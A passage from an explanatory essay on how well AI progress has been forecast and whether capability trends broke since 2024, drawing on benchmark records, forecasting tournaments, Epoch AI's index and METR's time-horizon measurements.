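Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought a wider distribution might have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was fairly sure he would still have given less than a 5% chance to a MATH score as high as 50.3%. Steinhardt had also paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, with no limit on the distribution's shape. The 2022 result was already at about the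 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. When his group released MATH, someone told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. In 2021 Steinhardt himself was surprised that the forecasters expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025.

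A reader of his post suggested that checking earlier benchmarks for leaps like the one on MATH might have helped. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The reader argued that even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH record of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a lower score a 41% chance. The MMLU record of 86.4%, set by OpenAI's GPT-4, was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far off on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had called that median too low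 at the time, because combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

He could also compare the reasons behind his forecast with what happened. He had expected MATH scores to rise through larger models, better prompting and more specialised training, and several of these did contribute. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. Two questions are too few to establish forecasting skill, but forecasters who had just seen one large jump were evidently able to allow for the next one.

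### The 2022 tournament

A much larger record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on a particular risk or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months.

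By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY, the third benchmark in the table, tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
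| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Some superforecasters seem to have missed the news about Minerva. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the record Minerva had just set. They later raised that forecast.

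These four misses are not independent evidence, because better language models drove the progress in every row. Anyone who underestimated language models would have been wrong on all four questions.

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, however. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

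Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group was more accurate than either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

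### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The lowest probabilities in the tournament's AI results were for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading maths contest for school pupils. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made forecasts about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which they later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year, and wrote a procedure for identifying that problem.

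Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money, using the logarithmic score to set the stakes. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. The stakes were unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so the lack of one would be only weak evidence for Christiano's forecast over Yudkowsky's.

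Other people gave it much better odds. One commenter on the bet said 30%. Another had bet the probability on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, down from 58% to 40%. The table scores these forecasts against what happened in 2025, although their exact conditions varied a little.

| Forecaster, 2021 or 2022 | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |
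| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| Commenter on the bet | 30% | 0.49 | 1.7 bits |
| Manifold, after the trade | 40% | 0.36 | 1.3 bits |

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

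Even this carefully worded bet left its deadline open to dispute. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest. In a comment on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped the bet and the market would both use the pre-contest deadline. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

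By then gold was much less surprising than it would have been in 2022. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, solved four of the six problems. General-purpose models were further behind. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), written before the contest, reports that the best of them could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USAMO, a similar American competition. In May 2025 Google announced that one of its models had solved a fairly hard problem from that competition.

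Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the American team, who rates an easy problem 5 and a "brutal" one 50. The models solved five problems, all rated 25 or lower. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and Google's May result was on a problem rated 30. No system solved the sixth problem of 2025, which was rated 50.

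The 2025 IMO had one hard problem instead of the usual two. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower in difficulty, so the 2025 models had an unusually good chance of solving five. With a second hard problem, models of the same ability might have solved only four and missed gold. Epoch AI does credit them with greater reliability, because they had one attempt at each problem and their five proofs had no gaps. Christiano had given a 8% chance to an AI winning gold, which happened, and a 4% chance to one solving the hardest problem, which did not happen that year because his procedure for choosing that problem picked the unsolved sixth.

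Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was "~no trend to extrapolate", and thought the result would therefore be little evidence of whether extending trends is a good way to forecast. By the summer of 2024 there were scores to extend, and four problems out of six was close to the gold threshold. The tournament's 2.3% is a fair measure of how badly people foresaw the result three years ahead, but not of what informed people believed in the last year.

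### Panels and surveys since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median doesn't show how wide the range of opinion is. The paper also reports that most of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

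In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. In June 2025, leading models without external tools had solved none of these problems, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

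The gap looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more right by luck about one time in 20, and a lucky score is more likely here because the benchmark's record is the best result of many models. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but five solved problems are too few to show by how much.

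A second LEAP question concerns task horizons, which the research organisation METR measures by how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI can do. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest task, in human working time, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result passed the public's median forecast before the survey closed and was less than half an hour short of the other two groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

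Wording has caused trouble for LEAP too. For some questions, panelists predict whether most of the panel will later say something has happened, rather than whether it will happen, because no simple measurement could settle the answer. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report after readers objected to how it had presented one such question.

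The forecasters in AI Digest's survey on 2025 were most accurate on benchmarks. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

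| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
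| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two rows have a second starting value because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open. Forecasters who answered late had an easier task on those questions. Some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because high scores might make their models look dangerous.

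The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

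The good benchmark forecasts may reflect skill, or the group may have leaned towards expecting fast progress in a year when progress was fast. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The survey's participants were also forecasting one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting two or three years ahead, as in the 2022 tournament.

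Experts have disagreed about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Superforecasters were still ahead at the time. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched them on its test, ForecastBench (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026).

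Cowen appears to have been right, if ForecastBench is a fair test. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the test contains only yes-or-no questions and that a program can score well by copying prices from prediction markets.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Driverless cars are the most familiar case of AI arriving later than predicted. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Both men gave dates but no probabilities, and both had a commercial interest in the technology. Their predictions show that executives were too optimistic, but are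 little evidence of what engineers in general believed.

On Metaculus, the crowd's forecast date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game, so the date depends on someone building and testing such a system as well as on general progress. The change is also weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because the earlier date may still prove more accurate.

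*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's authors judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected. They moved their estimate for the likely arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental tasks, to between 2029 and 2032.

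Two months after that assessment, the AI Futures Project again expected faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. He changed his date partly because of a new version of METR's measurements and partly because of new models. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

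The scenario was therefore too fast for its first year, but its authors' later, slower forecasts may have overcorrected. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the error is still growing. He compares the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than forecast and are getting longer more slowly. So forecasts based on benchmarks can be about right for the benchmarks but too optimistic about ordinary work.

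The opposite error appears in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which extended trends in computing power and put human-level AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges most of the report's assumptions right but its date about twenty years too late. The article compares the date with newer forecasts, because human-level AI has not yet arrived.

### A shock on the cost curve

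In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through problems at length before answering. R1 rivalled leading American models, and DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million on the main training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. On 27 January shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by 17%, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Investors had not expected the news, or at least had not expected other investors to react as they did, but we can't score this as a forecast because share prices don't state probabilities.

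Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued within days that V3's training cost was roughly what one should have expected. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out most of a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it somewhat weaker. Allowing for both, he thought a cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend. Eight times DeepSeek's $6 million is $48 million, and Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's comparable model at a few tens of millions.

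Amodei ran a competitor and used the same essay to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. He also published this calculation after V3 was released. But it uses a rate of decline that others can check against earlier models, and on his figures V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He did consider it new that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost, which a trend in training costs alone would not have predicted.

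## Have AI capabilities broken their trend since 2024?

The main measures of what language models can do have risen faster since 2024 than before, although the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 was about on trend. The clearest change is in the rate of improvement, and it is small by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. Evidence of a second acceleration since late 2025 is newer and comes mostly from one company.

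### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which each benchmark has a slope α as well as a difficulty D:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, σ is the S-shaped curve, and α controls how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A program adjusts all the values together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, while model B takes only the new test and scores 50%. A's two results show how much harder the new test is, so the method can rank B above A and above older models that took only the old test.

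Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A single score also can't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, do better than the method predicts on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

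Epoch AI looked for a break by fitting a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and the line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI's summary rounds this 85% increase in the rate to 90%.

The evidence for this bend is good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one on two measures that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line scored better on both. One measure implies odds of 5.7 to 1 for the bend, if both lines were equally likely beforehand. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI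 did not compare the bend with a smooth exponential curve, so the acceleration may have been gradual.

The detector in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which had raised false alarms in 38% of simulations, also places the break in April 2024. It estimates a speedup by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of two the researchers required for a detection. The two analyses share most of their data, so the second adds little independent evidence.

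### Why did the slope change?

The usual explanation for the break is reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI's method can explain this gap because it fits two line segments that have to meet, so a sudden jump in capabilities in September would make the estimated break earlier.

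The record score jumped in September, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 136.6 for o1-mini, according to a later table from Epoch AI. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, that put o1-mini about seven months ahead of trend.

The end of a slow year may also explain part of the apparent break. In the same table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and 13 months later the record was only 127.6. Models without reasoning then gained another ten points by February 2025, or about 11 a year, so progress had picked up before the first reasoning model came out. The size of the slow year's effect is uncertain because GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of almost ten points.

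After the break, the rate stayed roughly constant for almost two years. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, about two years ahead of the trend from before April 2024. This lead built up gradually over many releases from several developers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the change also appears elsewhere, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and measured how well each one predicted the following six months. This is a harder test than fitting the whole series afterwards, because a curve with many parameters can closely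 match the data it was fitted to and still predict later data badly.

On the first three measures, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers could not determine an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

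WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on. The other three measures consist largely of maths and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that can't be checked this way. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real break.

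### METR's time horizon

METR's main series tracks the time horizon at 50% success, rather than the 80% in the LEAP question. METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

A person takes time t to complete the task, h is the horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. METR then plots the logarithm of h against release dates, so steady doubling of h appears as a straight line.

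In January 2026, METR published a new version of the test with 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The doubling time depends on where the series starts and which task set METR used.

| Start of the series | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

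The new figure in the first row still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest. The new tasks made recent growth look faster because they lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The difference of 20 to 35 days between the columns therefore reflects the choice of tasks.

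The difference between the first and last rows is much too large for this to explain, and it appears with both sets of tasks. It is also similar to the change in Epoch AI's index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula for converting capability into time horizons, in which one doubling of the horizon equals about 4.5 points on the index. By this formula, the index's old rate of 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 196 days, and its rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 corresponds to one every 117 days. The paper derives the formula from METR's earlier results, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

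In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction reduced recent time horizons by up to 20%, which hardly changes the trend. In the January figures, the time horizon doubled every 116 days between a GPT-4 version of November 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 two years later. If the correction reduced the later model's horizon by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 122 days.

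Errors in the human times are harder to assess. METR (2026) notes that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed, and that a different averaging method would raise the average times by about 25%. An error that affects all tasks equally would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. The data are weakest for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

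The shortage of long tasks also limits the task lengths the series can measure. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the best model had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR regards results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore shows a break in 2024 but not whether progress has sped up or slowed since spring 2026.

### Cybersecurity tasks

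The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months as newer models came out. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

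Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. A model that beats the eight-month trend may only be continuing the acceleration that led to the revision. Beating the revised 4.7-month trend is stronger evidence of a break, particularly because models from two companies did so within a few weeks of each other. But two results so close together aren't enough to tell whether this was a jump or another change of slope.

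There are also signs of a change outside the tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked after Mythos, and treats the spike as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. More people searching for flaws could cause a similar spike, so the disclosures don't directly measure the models' ability.

### A large rise without a baseline

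The steep rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely, is not necessarily a measurable break in trend. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup.

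The March score was the first on this benchmark, so there was no earlier trend for later scores to break. The foundation's earlier benchmarks can't be used to establish one because they consist of different tasks. By September there were three scores, and whether they show an acceleration depends on the scale. The record rose by about 7 percentage points a month until July and 24 a month afterwards. But the odds of success (successes divided by failures) roughly tripled every month until July and grew slightly more slowly after that.

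The software around the model affects the score as much as the model does. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that included OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts. That setup added 37 points, more than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. A trend line from 0.5% to 99.9% would therefore mix progress in models with progress in the software around them.

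### Exponential growth or a series of S-curves?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same METR data are compatible with a coming plateau. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, which on the curve they use is at half the eventual ceiling.

The paper first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. The best horizons around that date were 91 minutes in April and 110 in July, and the curve typically missed the data by about five minutes. Its ceiling, which the paper does not emphasise, must therefore be roughly 200 minutes, twice the horizon at the inflection point. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had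 a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks, though with a very wide margin of error. Mythos Preview's horizon of about 17 hours is five times the ceiling, so even a large measurement error could not reconcile it with this curve.

The curve fitted well partly because the researchers measured errors in minutes, while METR measures them on a logarithmic scale. Forecasting 10.8 minutes for a model with a true horizon of 5.4 minutes is wrong by a factor of two but gives a squared error of only 29, whereas a forecast just 10% too high for a model with a 162-minute horizon gives 262. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models and is weak evidence about long-term growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's curve is not fair.

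Their second model is more interesting. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the underlying language model and one for reasoning:

horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

Here a and b are constants. As the base levels off, growth in reasoning can keep the product looking exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate, and levels off once the last curve has passed its inflection point. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. After that, further exponential growth would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

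The two readings make nearly the same forecast until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's curve keeps doubling while the two-curve model's flattens. METR's original seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about six hours in July, so both forecasts should be near that figure. Mythos Preview had already reached almost three times that in April. Both the two-curve model and METR's original trend were therefore much too low before their forecasts were due to diverge.

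Neither result rules out a plateau, which could start later and at a higher level than the fitted curves implied. METR's test cannot show whether there is a plateau above 16 hours, but a lasting one should also flatten Epoch AI's index. The record on that index stood at 162.5 from June until at least early August 2026. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174 by November. A two-month pause is weak evidence of a plateau on this index, since GPT-4 held the record for almost a year.

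Epoch AI's separate trend lines for models with and without reasoning support the claim that reasoning drove much of the recent growth. No model without reasoning has set a record since February 2025, but developers have since put reasoning into almost all their best models. The underlying models may have stopped improving, or developers may not have released a strong model without reasoning since then.

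### Was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of trend?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 caused public alarm, especially about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Those who were alarmed could point to data, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, countered that the model was near the existing trend on Epoch AI's index.

| Measure | Trend used for comparison | Mythos Preview |
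|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks | Doubling every 4.7 months | Above trend |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 196 days, predicting about 9 hours | About 17 hours, but unreliable |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 89 days, predicting about 15 hours | About 17 hours, but unreliable |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Anthropic's own models, 13.6 points a year | 5.8 points above trend |
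| Epoch AI's index | Best models from all developers | Near trend, according to Marcus |

The two METR predictions are new calculations that start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025. Mythos Preview was far above the long-run trend but only slightly above the faster trend since 2024. On this measure, its result looks more like a continuation of the earlier break than a new one.

Anthropic's figure comes from its own trend analysis, published in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It fitted a line to eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points over this line equals about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released shortly afterwards, was only one point above the line, within the margin of error. Whatever improved Mythos Preview had not yet improved Anthropic's other models as much.

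Anthropic's analysis and Marcus's claim can both be right, because they use different baselines. Anthropic was behind the best developers before Mythos. In November 2025 its leading model scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, while the record was 153.1. Catching up with the record would put a model above Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. That three-point gap would account for about half of Mythos Preview's lead if the two indexes use similar units.

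Marcus's claim is hard to check directly because Epoch AI's table of scores to August 2026 has no entry for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is a useful substitute, since it also exceeded the trend on cybersecurity tasks. A line through the record scores since September 2024 predicts about 160 for its release date, and the standard version scored 158.7 and the more powerful Pro version 161.7. A model can therefore be well ahead of trend in cybersecurity while its general ability is on trend. Marcus's reply about general ability thus does little to show that the alarm about cybersecurity was unfounded.

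### Has a second acceleration begun?

Newer data make it harder to argue that Mythos was a one-time jump with no lasting change in the rate of improvement, which was a plausible reading of the models Anthropic had released by summer 2026. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic and examined results for its unreleased models. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia reads METR's chart as a change from about 15 points a year to 29.

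The unreleased models are important to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), thezvi concedes that a single jump at Mythos was a valid reading of the public models alone. With the unreleased models included, the later points are too high to fit that reading. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 before METR's report, was about 1.7 times.

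The finding is less firm than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers the scatter in the data but not the analysts' choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times. If Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up, this lower figure is closer to the truth. But if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, their old scores were inflated, and 1.4 is too low.

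Epoch AI's public index shows a similar pattern for the industry as a whole. The record score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 22 points a year, roughly one and a half times the earlier rate of 14. But from October 2025 to early August 2026, the rate was about 15 points a year, so the whole apparent acceleration depends on the newest scores. Some of the recent rise could also come from a change in the scale, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds models. GPT-4 is now at 122 on Globaia's chart, compared with about 126 in Epoch AI's earlier tables.

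AI companies' revenue has also accelerated. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic's share increases, the total can accelerate even if neither company does. The top score on a capability index can also start rising faster when a developer that improves faster takes the lead.

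METR guesses that most of Anthropic's speedup in October 2026, perhaps 80%, came from the company's use of AI in its own research. If each better model speeds up work on the next, the slope should keep rising. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Globaia also reports that writers at Scheme think the scores fit a one-time jump just as well. If a single larger training run produced that jump, they put the real speedup at only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

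Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence that would help decide between these explanations. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Until other developers allow similar access or the public series gain a few more data points, the 2024 change of slope will remain much better established than the one at Anthropic.

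## How often has each occurred, and why do they not coincide?

We need to know how often trends break to judge whether a change like the one in 2024 is unusual. AI Impacts counted jumps in 38 technological trends from 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. The table gives its totals, with jump sizes measured in years ahead of trend.

| | Ten years or more | A hundred years or more | Ten years or more, robust | A hundred years or more, robust |
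|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
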